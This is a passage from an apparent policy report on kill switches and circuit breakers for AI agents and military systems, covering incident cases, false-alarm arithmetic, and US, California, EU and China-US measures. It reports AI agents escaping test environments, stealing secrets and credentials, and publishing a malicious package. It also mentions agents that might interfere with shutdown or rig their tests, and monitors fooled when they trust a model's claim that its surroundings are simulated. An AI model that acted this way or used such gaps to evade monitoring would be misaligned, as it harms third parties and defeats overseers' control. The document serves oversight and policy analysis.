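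The last column gives little support to the idea that haste caused these failures. The strongest hint of haste is OpenAI's quick restart in July, but its report gives no reason for the timing. It is also unclear whether more testing time would have helped, because the AI incidents happened during tests. Running more such tests without securing them would have created more opportunities for a break-in.

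The laboratories lacked a check of the test itself. At all three, some agents faced tasks they couldn't solve within the rules, or wrongly believed they couldn't. AISI now also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It admits that it judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Rapid progress can make such a judgement outdated even if nobody is cutting corners.

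### Where a circuit breaker could have acted

The public record does not show that the operator's own circuit breaker contained the harm in any of the seven cases. The Cruise car stopped after the collision, but apparently moved again. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, which the company at first found somewhat encouraging. When researchers reran the model from points in the record of that attack, it usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

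The clearest automatic halt came from a third party. PyPI, the public registry where Anthropic's model had published its malicious package, automatically removed the package after about an hour. Fifteen systems had installed it by then. If the installs were evenly spaced, removal after 10 minutes would have spared about 12 systems. The actual number might have been lower, because some of the systems were automated scanners, which may install new packages soon after they appear. The removal also had no effect on the credentials the model had already taken.

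OpenAI and Anthropic had the best signal for triggering a breaker. Their agents were supposed to be offline, so any connection to the open internet meant that something was wrong, and a breaker triggered by such a connection would have had few false alarms. OpenAI's agents were online for about 76 hours before they first extracted anything from Hugging Face, so even a breaker that took a day to act would have been fast enough, provided that the agents could not interfere with it. The signal was weaker at AISI because staff had deliberately allowed internet access, and a breaker would have had to distinguish unusual traffic from ordinary downloads.

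How often a circuit breaker trips falsely depends heavily on what it monitors. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million records, a first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, but only seven runs were genuine break-ins. A breaker that tripped on those signs would have halted about 1.3 million runs for each real break-in, mostly in settings where a web address is harmless. A device that monitored the network connection of a sealed machine would have had far less to sort through.

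A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also repeat the model's mistakes if it relies on the model's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its old incidents and found that they would have missed the malicious package, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. The company says its live blocking monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

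The Patriot crews had the same problem with hardware. A circuit breaker that relied on the faulty identification signal would not have stopped the missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, inside which crews may not fire at anything. This rule works even if a transponder is broken, because it depends on the aircraft's location, but an enemy who learns the route can also use it to get in.

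Waymo's case falls in between. A company could bar its whole fleet from a stretch of road as soon as one car enters a closed zone there, which might keep out the cars behind it. But the first car would have to detect that it had entered the zone, and the original fault was a failure to detect it. Road crews or the police could report the car instead, though this would delay the response by some minutes. For Cruise and Baidu, the published accounts don't give enough detail to show whether a usable signal existed.

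### Why the record is mostly failures

These cases can't show how often circuit breakers work. A breaker that halts an agent after two seconds leaves no victim, no official inquiry and little reason for anyone to publish a report. Suppose automated systems develop 1,000 serious faults and breakers stop 900 of them. If outsiders hear about 1 percent of the successes and 90 percent of the failures, the public record will contain 9 successes and 90 failures. A reader would conclude that breakers fail 91 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent.

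Unnoticed failures distort the record in the other direction. Anthropic looked for its incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in September, saw nothing to suggest that the company's own systems would have caught them. Other developers may have had similar incidents and never searched for them. A count of published incidents can therefore make the developer that searched hardest look the most dangerous.

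Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised limits. By his account, the company did not answer. To estimate how often halts succeed, a researcher would need that number from several developers and a log of every halt, including those triggered by false alarms.

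## Designs and laws for stopping civilian AI systems

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute were running their own agents in July 2026, so their staff could stop them. A business that uses AI often relies on other companies to stop a system. A retailer's customer-service agent might use one company's software, a second's model and a third's data centre. The retailer and its three suppliers could each stop part of the system, but whoever notices the fault may not control the part that needs to be stopped.

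### Where a halt can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. They call whoever has technical control of a switch its "intervention owner", and note that this may not be the company that developed or owns the AI. At each level a halt can be narrow or broad. Typical examples are:

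| Level | Narrow halt | Broad halt | Who usually holds the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | Data-centre operator |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses | Network operators |
| Model access | Suspend one account | Stop the model for everyone | Company hosting the model |
| Agent software | Stop one agent | Block every agent that uses the same software | Business using the agent, or its software supplier |

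The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to coordinate broader halts.

A narrow halt does less damage but requires more information. Suppose an agent is running on 8 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. An operator who knows which 8 can disconnect them without affecting anyone else. If the operator knows only that the agent is somewhere in the building, they must either let it run or disconnect the other 99,992 chips as well. Good records of where each agent runs make a halt less disruptive, so people are more willing to order one early.

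In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users. The department lifted the controls later that month.

Even within one company, it may be unclear who can order a halt. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to examine a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. The documents name someone who can expand a model's use, but they describe a power to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it. Companies may have assigned this power internally without publishing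 the name. If they haven't, staff would have to work out who holds it during an emergency, which would delay the decision.

### Slowing before stopping

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a market for AI agents with a circuit breaker that would track prices, transactions and how quickly agents create new tools. The paper also proposes capability limits that would apply if an agent began rapidly creating other agents or if success rates on benchmark tasks suddenly jumped. Software could then quarantine the agents involved and ration their computing power.

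In its early stages, the breaker slows agents down. Suppose an agent that normally makes 100 requests a minute suddenly makes 5,000, and the breaker limits it to 200. If the requests are harmful, the damage builds up more slowly, and people have 25 times as long to respond before it reaches a given level. If the requests are harmless, the agent can still work at twice its normal rate. Slowing an agent lengthens the intervention window and automating the decision shortens the response, so both help to meet the timing condition. But slowing does little against harm from a single action, such as one large payment.

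The paper also suggests a tiny charge on every interaction, which would discourage surges before they reach any threshold. At a tenth of a cent each, 100 requests a minute cost 10 cents and 5,000 cost $5. A badly designed agent might still pay, and the paper acknowledges that such charges have drawbacks.

If slowing isn't enough, the breaker pauses non-essential activity until analysts have classified the anomaly and contained any danger. The paper also calls for a safe way to resume work after an unwarranted halt. It gives no numerical thresholds for the breaker and no deadline for the analysis, although each hour of delay costs innocent users money. Those losses would put operators under pressure to restart early, and a fault can return after a restart, as it did in Waymo's freeway service.

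Agents also pass work to other agents. If one agent has divided a job among 20 others, stopping it may leave the 20 running. The paper therefore proposes reliable tracking of everything an agent has started or delegated. It also proposes hiding the details of monitoring from agents so that they can't exploit that information. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish their thresholds, which makes a magnet effect possible.

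All of this is a design for a future market, and the paper reports no trial of it.

### A hundred false trips for each true one

Any such breaker has to pick out a few harmful runs among many harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 runs a day and one of them is harmful. Its detector catches 99 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On an average day:

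false trips = 9,999 × 1% ≈ 100

true trips = 1 × 99% ≈ 1

The detector correctly classifies about 99 percent of runs, yet about 99 percent of its halts are false because harmless runs far outnumber harmful ones. Catching every harmful run would hardly change this. To get only one false halt for each correct one, the company would have to cut the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

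If a person needs 15 minutes to examine each halt, 100 false trips a day take 25 hours to review. Three or four full-time reviewers could manage that, but they would see about a hundred harmless runs for every harmful one. They would soon expect a false alarm each time, and might approve the harmful run along with the rest.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first detector only slows a run, and a second, equally accurate detector decides whether to stop it. If their errors are unrelated, the second detector wrongly stops 1 percent of the 100 innocent runs that the first one slowed, or one a day. Together they still catch about 98 percent of harmful runs. But if both detectors rely on the model's own account of its actions, they may well make the same mistakes, and the second check adds much less.

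### How competition loosens thresholds

A company can also reduce false trips by loosening its threshold. Suppose a looser setting produces 10 false trips a day but catches 80 percent of harmful runs instead of 99. Suppose also that each false trip costs the company $50 in staff time and delayed work. A harmful run would do $100,000 of damage, of which the company would pay $30,000 and outsiders would bear the rest.

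If the company has a rival, some customers leave when the breaker interrupts their work. Suppose losing them costs the company another $50 per false trip. The table shows the breaker's average daily value after subtracting the cost of false trips.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the company without a rival | $24,700 | $23,500 |
| Value to the company with a rival | $19,700 | $23,000 |
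| Value to everyone, including outsiders | $94,000 | $79,500 |

The company does slightly better with the strict setting when it has no rival, but when it has one, it earns $3,300 more a day by loosening the threshold, although society loses $14,500. The last row leaves out lost customers because the rival gains what the company loses. Customers notice when a breaker interrupts their work but rarely learn what harm it prevented, so a company gets little credit for a strict setting.

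Requiring every company to use the strict setting would remove the reason for customers to leave. This rule is harder to write for AI agents than for share prices, because the same threshold can affect two companies' systems differently. A regulator could instead require each breaker to catch a certain share of staged harmful runs.

*Distributional AGI Safety* describes the same pressure on the agents themselves. Safety checks add computing costs and delays, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The paper proposes safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but notes that their costs and risks are hard to estimate in advance for complex tasks.

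Thresholds can also loosen without anyone deciding to take more risk. In one scenario from Carlucci and colleagues, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Suppose a rule guards against a disaster that would occur about once every two years. There is a 78 percent chance that the disaster won't occur in the first six months. If it doesn't, and the rule raises 100 false alarms a day, it will have raised about 18,000 by then and caught nothing. Removing it would look sensible, even though it may work as intended.

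In this scenario, other safeguards weaken at the same time because they all face pressure for productivity. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and don't claim to have found this at any company. AI developers publish little about their thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether competition has already loosened them.

### Whether a breaker excuses less testing

A company that believes its circuit breaker will contain any failure may see less reason to test, as the risk compensation in the race models would predict. Whether the public ends up less safe depends on how many failures the breaker can contain.

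Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance each year of a failure that costs $100 million. Half of these failures develop slowly, and a circuit breaker cuts their cost to $20 million. The other half cause immediate damage, which the breaker does not reduce.

| | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Full testing, no breaker | $10 million |
| Full testing and a breaker | $6 million |
| Less testing, which doubles the chance of failure, and a breaker | $12 million |

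In this example, if the company cut testing because it had installed the breaker, it would have been safer without the breaker. If the breaker could contain every failure, the last figure would be $4 million, and trading testing for the breaker would be worthwhile. Before cutting its tests, a company would therefore need to know which failures its breaker misses, which it can learn only by testing.

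The breaker also needs its own tests. To show that it misses fewer than 1 percent of harmful runs, a company would need about 300 varied trials without a miss, as with the weapons tested in combat. It may have to repeat these trials for each new model because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, monitors tuned to an old model can be badly matched to its successor from the first day. A company that releases models quickly therefore has more testing to do.

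There is no good evidence yet on whether AI companies reduce testing after they install breakers. The main kill-switch bill in Congress would not require them to test a model before release, so a company could comply and still test less. Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, does not appear to regard shutdown as a substitute for testing. He is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

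### Dependent services and copies out of reach

Halting an AI system can itself harm people who rely on it. Suppose 2,000 clinics each use a model to check 100 prescriptions a day, and it catches one dangerous error in every 20,000 prescriptions. Shutting it down for five days would let 50 dangerous errors through unless pharmacists caught them.

A clinic can prepare for a shutdown by keeping an older version of the model or a manual procedure ready. But the older version may have the same fault, and staff who never practise the manual procedure will be slow at it. An official who knows that clinics rely on a model will also want more proof before stopping it, which delays the decision.

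Operators can stop only the copies of an AI system that they control, and in July OpenAI at first missed one of its own. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can shut down its own service but not other people's copies, which data-centre and network operators would have to find and stop one by one.

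When Lieu called in August for Congress to pass his bill that year, he referred to unauthorised hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). A kill switch works best on these models because their developers have not released the weights.

A system might also interfere with its own shutdown, which is a reason to keep the controls where it can't reach them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

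Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require large operators to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. The department would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model or switching to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

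The bill covers a system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue test could delay coverage of new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so it might escape the rules until 2028 unless officials treated it as a continuation of an older one. Companies now replace their leading models within months, so some models could be obsolete before the law applied to them. The department could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

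An operator would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. These incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and loss of control. The deadline is much too long for an emergency halt. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets within six hours of an alert, so an official who learned of such an incident on day 15 would be too late to stop it. The report would still be useful for trying to prevent another one, and to other companies with the same weakness.

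Once the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the operator to slow, suspend or shut down the model, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The operator could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The operator could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

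Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from a model, or about $1.4 million a day, the higher maximum is more than 14 times its daily earnings from the model. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. The government could still ask a court to make it comply.

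The bill's most questionable provision excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". All the AI-agent incidents in the case reports, at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, happened during tests. Lawyers could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test, but the bill does not settle this. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

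Some exclusion is reasonable because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded might test less. Congress could exclude only behaviour that stays inside the test environment, which would protect ordinary tests but still require companies to report a break-in at another company.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it isn't passed by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

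### The Senate, California and Europe

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports.

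Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Paul's objection that the requirement is too broad is reasonable if "advanced" has no clear definition. The House bill's tests for computing cost and revenue address much of this objection, although a prescription service that relied on a covered model could still lose access to it.

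The objection blocked a fast route through the Senate but did not formally kill the bill. The day before, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators already expected no movement on this bill or two other AI bills.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18 that gave state officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order does not require a kill switch. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down fully and promptly. When he announced the order, he said that an AI kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor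 issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

The ideas in Newsom's order go further than the House bill on two points. First, an independent organisation would keep verifying that the switch works. The House bill requires an audit only after a company reports that it has carried out a shutdown order, so a company could discover in the middle of an emergency that its switch is broken. Second, Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the experts were to consider extending the state's definition of critical safety incidents to loss of control, with the Hugging Face attack as the example. The extended definition would cover an incident the House bill may exclude.

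Congress could limit what California does. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors has since outlined a version that would preserve stricter state laws, but no text had appeared by November 26.

The European Union already has a narrower stop requirement in law. Article 14 of its 2024 AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. This gives control of the switch to the organisation using the system, which is close to the harm. But a person has to notice the problem and press the button, and stopping one employer's system leaves others with the same fault running. The EU has postponed the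 requirement to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review.

The UK has no comparable law. The government listed no bill on frontier models in its AI update of September 7, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. For now, the National Cyber Security Centre offers British organisations non-binding advice on emergency controls.

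| Measure | Who could order a halt | What would justify it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, or the operator | For a government order, a covered incident that has already occurred | In a House committee at last report |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
| California's order | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Recommendations were due on November 16; the order requires no switch |
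| EU AI Act | People overseeing a high-risk system | Their own judgement | Law, but the duty starts in 2027 or 2028 |
| UK | No specific power | None set | No frontier AI bill announced |

### Who should decide, and on what proof

The case for leaving the decision to companies is that they have the information and can act quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it halted its own test. But a company loses revenue when it halts a system, while outsiders bear part of the harm if it keeps running, so the company has a reason to wait too long. Supporters of the House bill add that a company may not be able to stop its own model. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that it can.

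A government department loses no revenue from a halt, but it knows less about the system and is open to political pressure. The June order against Anthropic shows that the federal government can already force a halt without a kill-switch law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has no coherent framework for when to use this power. The House bill would improve on this because it requires a finding, consultation, an appeal process and a report to Congress.

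Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for AI kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill specifies who, but it is weaker on when, because it sets no standard of proof for finding that an incident occurred and its definition of loss of control includes no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that rigged its own tests to pass them might count as loss of control, since its developer did not intend that goal. The bill requires a proportionate response, so officials could hardly shut down a whole model for that, but they would have wide discretion over what counts as proportionate.

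The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes the harshest view. The title is exaggerated, but the danger is real, because an official who can stop a widely used model can also stop it by mistake, causing a false trip on a national scale. Suppose a real emergency occurs once every five years and officials wrongly declare one every year. They would order five mistaken shutdowns for each justified one.

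The amount of proof should depend on how much a halt costs. A halt is worthwhile if:

probability that the danger is real > cost of the halt ÷ harm it would prevent

If slowing one account costs $1,000 and could prevent $1 million of damage, it is worth doing when the probability of that damage is at least 0.1 percent. If shutting a model down for a day costs its users $50 million and could prevent $200 million of damage, officials should be at least 25 percent sure that the damage would otherwise occur. Software can reasonably slow an account by itself, but shutting down a model requires people who can examine the evidence.

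Officials rarely have good evidence on the first day of an emergency. Under the House bill, an emergency order would have no expiry date, so one based on an early mistake could stay in force until the department or a court lifted it. Congress could make each order lapse after a few days unless officials produced stronger evidence. Officials could then act early on a suspicion without keeping a harmless model switched off for months.

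## Halting machines between rival militaries

No one can halt two armies at war the way an exchange can halt all its traders at once or a government can order a company to stop a model. If one army's machines stop while the other's keep firing, the army that stopped may lose the battle, and both commanders know this beforehand. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no way to "call timeout" in war.

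### Halt or continue

Suppose the automated systems of two armies start firing at each other after a sensor error. Each army must choose whether to halt its machines or let them continue before it knows what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs, with the first army's listed first.

| | Second army halts | Second army continues |
|---|---|---|
| First army halts | 0, 0 | −100, +20 |
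| First army continues | +20, −100 | −60, −60 |

If the second army halts, the first gains 20 by continuing. If the second army continues, the first loses 60 by continuing and 100 by halting. Continuing is better either way, so both continue and each loses 60, although neither would lose anything if both halted. A referee who could stop both at once would prevent that loss.

This result depends on the +20, which assumes that it pays to strike a rival that has stopped. Often it doesn't, because an army that does so after an accident may start a war it never wanted. Suppose it loses 20 instead of gaining 20. Each army would now prefer to halt if it were confident enough that the other would halt too. If p is the probability that the rival halts, halting is better when:

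100 × (1 − p) < 20 × p + 60 × (1 − p), or p > 67%

The obstacle is now trust, and anything that makes the rival more likely to halt, or reduces the loss from halting alone, can help. For example, a breaker could stop only offensive weapons and leave air defences running. If that cut the loss from halting alone from 100 to 70, each army would need to be only 33 percent confident that the other would halt. With the original payoffs, this breaker would change nothing, because losing 70 is still worse than losing 60.

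### When one side should halt alone

Some failures don't involve a rival's machines at all. When a Patriot battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, holding fire gives the enemy an advantage only if the missile is real. More generally, an army should halt alone if:

chance of a mistake × harm the halt would prevent > chance of a real attack × extra loss from halting

Suppose a battery detects something that has a 90 percent chance of being a friendly aircraft with a crew of two and a 10 percent chance of being a missile that would kill 10 soldiers. Firing would cause an average of 1.8 deaths and holding fire would cause 1, so the battery should hold fire. If the missile would kill 30 soldiers, holding fire would cause an average of 3 deaths, and the battery should fire.

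A halt can also be worthwhile when the rival is shooting. Suppose a navigation fault sends 20 drones across a border, where they start trading fire with the rival's guard posts. If their owner orders them to stop firing and fly home, it may lose all 20, which are worth $1 million at $50,000 each. If letting them fight on carries a 1 percent chance of a war that costs $10 billion, the expected cost is $100 million. The owner should stop the drones even if it is sure the rival will keep firing.

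One-sided halts of this kind put fewer lives at risk as machines replace people at the front. A rival that fires on halted drones destroys equipment but kills nobody, unless the drones were protecting soldiers. In a full-scale war, a halt across a whole army would rarely pass the test, because the attack is certainly real, but an army with 60 missile batteries could switch off one that was malfunctioning.

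### A breaker tied to the intensity of fighting

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty to make up for the lack of an outside authority over rival militaries. States would agree on an "escalation metric", which might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Every military AI system would have to contain a circuit breaker linked to this metric. If the metric rose too fast, the breakers on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action, while surveillance and reconnaissance systems kept running so that commanders could see what was happening.

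The proposal doesn't give a formula or a threshold, and it recommends that the Pentagon test the idea in simulations. One problem is that armies with different sensors could get different counts. Suppose the breaker trips when the number of active launchers doubles within ten minutes, and the true number rises from 40 to 90. One army detects all 90 and halts. The other misses 15 hidden launchers, counts 75 and continues, so the first army has halted alone even though neither side cheated.

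An army could also falsify the count. If a decoy launcher costs $2,000, an army could spend $100,000 on 50 of them and might be able to pause a rival's offensive when it chose. It would know which launchers were fake and could leave them out of its own count. Even honest armies might rush to attack as the metric neared its threshold, as Chinese investors rushed to sell in 2016.

The paper acknowledges that a breaker could favour an aggressor that stays below the threshold, for instance by seizing one village at a time. It suggests designing the metric to detect subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. It also accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats if that keeps a skirmish from becoming a wider war. But a government that expects to be the defender has little reason to accept those terms. Software would also have to work out which side was defending, and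 governments at war seldom agree on that.

If a circuit breaker halts a unit whenever it loses contact with the rest of the army, the enemy can stop the unit with a jammer. If the breaker lets the unit keep fighting without contact, the breaker will often fail in modern wars because armies jam each other constantly.

### Limits inside each weapon

Simpler designs limit how long a weapon may operate, how far it may go, or how many times it may fire before a person renews its permission. Directive 3000.09 already requires American weapons to stay within limits on time and area. An army can adopt such limits without its rival's consent, and they contain its own failures even if the rival adopts none. They also cap the number of shots in an accidental exchange. If each side has 50 launchers and each launcher may fire four times, the exchange ends after at most 400 shots.

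An enemy can't easily falsify a weapon's internal clock or its count of its own shots. Position is easier to falsify, because fake satellite-navigation signals can make a drone that has strayed 10 kilometres appear to be inside its permitted area. Jamming doesn't disable a clock or a counter, but it prevents commanders from renewing permission, so the weapons stop fighting as they reach their limits.

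The number of shots is the hardest limit to set. A ship whose defences are allowed to fire only four times will probably be hit if 12 missiles arrive together. A swarm of 1,000 drones, each allowed two strikes, can carry out 2,000 strikes before anyone has to approve another. A cap on the whole swarm would prevent this, but the drones would have to communicate to keep count, which makes the cap vulnerable to jamming.

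Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't know how it would work in practice. He would accept autonomous weapons for some battlefield tasks but keep people in charge of escalation. He reasons that an officer can follow an ambiguous order, such as to use force in self-defence but not start a war, while an AI system may not understand the consequences in the same way. This arrangement doesn't rely on a number that an enemy could falsify, but an enemy can still deceive the officer or jam the officer's link to the machines.

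### The hotline and the naval agreement

Rival powers have built some safeguards without an outside authority to enforce them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to get through. The two governments agreed the following June to set up a hotline, which began as a teleprinter line. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to explain to Soviet leaders why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship. Soviet leaders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for the start of an American intervention.

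The hotline helped only because both leaders wanted to avoid a misunderstanding and had enough time to read a message before acting. In the earlier example of two machines provoking each other, 20 responses took two seconds. A leader who needed ten minutes to read a message, consult advisers and reply would take 300 times as long as the whole exchange. A hotline could still prevent a second exchange by letting one side explain that the first was an accident. The other side would need some reason to believe the explanation, since a deliberate attacker could send the same message.

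American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea through the 1960s, and some ships collided. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres, and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss complaints.

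Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not end. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Relations between the two governments also improved in 1972, so the agreement may not be the only reason encounters became rarer. The agreement was easy to keep because it didn't require either navy to give up any ships, and a captain could see whether the other side was breaking it.

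This agreement is a better model for fast machines than the hotline, because its rules apply before anyone fires and don't depend on a message getting through during an encounter. Engineers could program an uncrewed boat to stay 500 metres from foreign warships and never lock its targeting radar onto them. Annual meetings would be too slow, though, if a software update could change how the boats behave overnight.

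### Petrov's doubts

On a September night in 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet satellite early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. As Scharre tells the story, Petrov knew the system was new and did not trust it. He also thought a real American attack would involve many more missiles. He called the radar stations, which should have been able to detect missiles coming over the horizon, and they had detected none. He still put the chance of a real attack at about 50 percent, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

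Another officer with Petrov's doubts might have reported an attack, so the case is poor evidence that a person will reliably catch a false alarm. A report wouldn't necessarily have led to war either, because his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. Designers could copy two advantages Petrov had: a separate radar that didn't share the satellites' fault, and missiles that would stay in their silos unless people decided to launch them.

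He also had time to make a call. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, while a fight between drones could end before a call was answered. Scharre sees a legitimate case for using AI in nuclear warning because faster and more reliable detection could give leaders more time to decide.

His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a modern language model might reason as Petrov did, because it can be trained to be cautious and to consider the stakes. That is possible, but GPT-5.2 also looked cautious in Payne's crisis games until it faced a deadline.

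### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached an accord in Peru on AI and nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House statement at the time covered only the decision to use the weapons. Under that wording, either country could still rely on AI to detect an attack, the task the Soviet system failed at in 1983.

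Even this took some effort. At talks in Switzerland earlier that year, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Neither passage defines what counts as an incident.

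Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

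Triolo also noted that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Warnings sent through the channel can't arrive before those reports do, and companies can be slow to notice an incident, as OpenAI was in July. A warning that arrived weeks late could still stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, if that government had not already retaliated.

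China's foreign ministry announced in September that China and the US would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry gave few details, and it is unclear whether the two countries have signed the memorandum.

Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19 and told reporters the next day that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would begin. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the first formal AI dialogue, held in the United States in September. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date of the second, but it is unclear whether it took place.

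Bessent also announced a broader understanding about war. He described it in two ways in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. Only the first version would require a person to approve each shot by a ship's missile defences. The second would do little to prevent a flash war, which could grow out of a border skirmish that nobody launched as a major operation.

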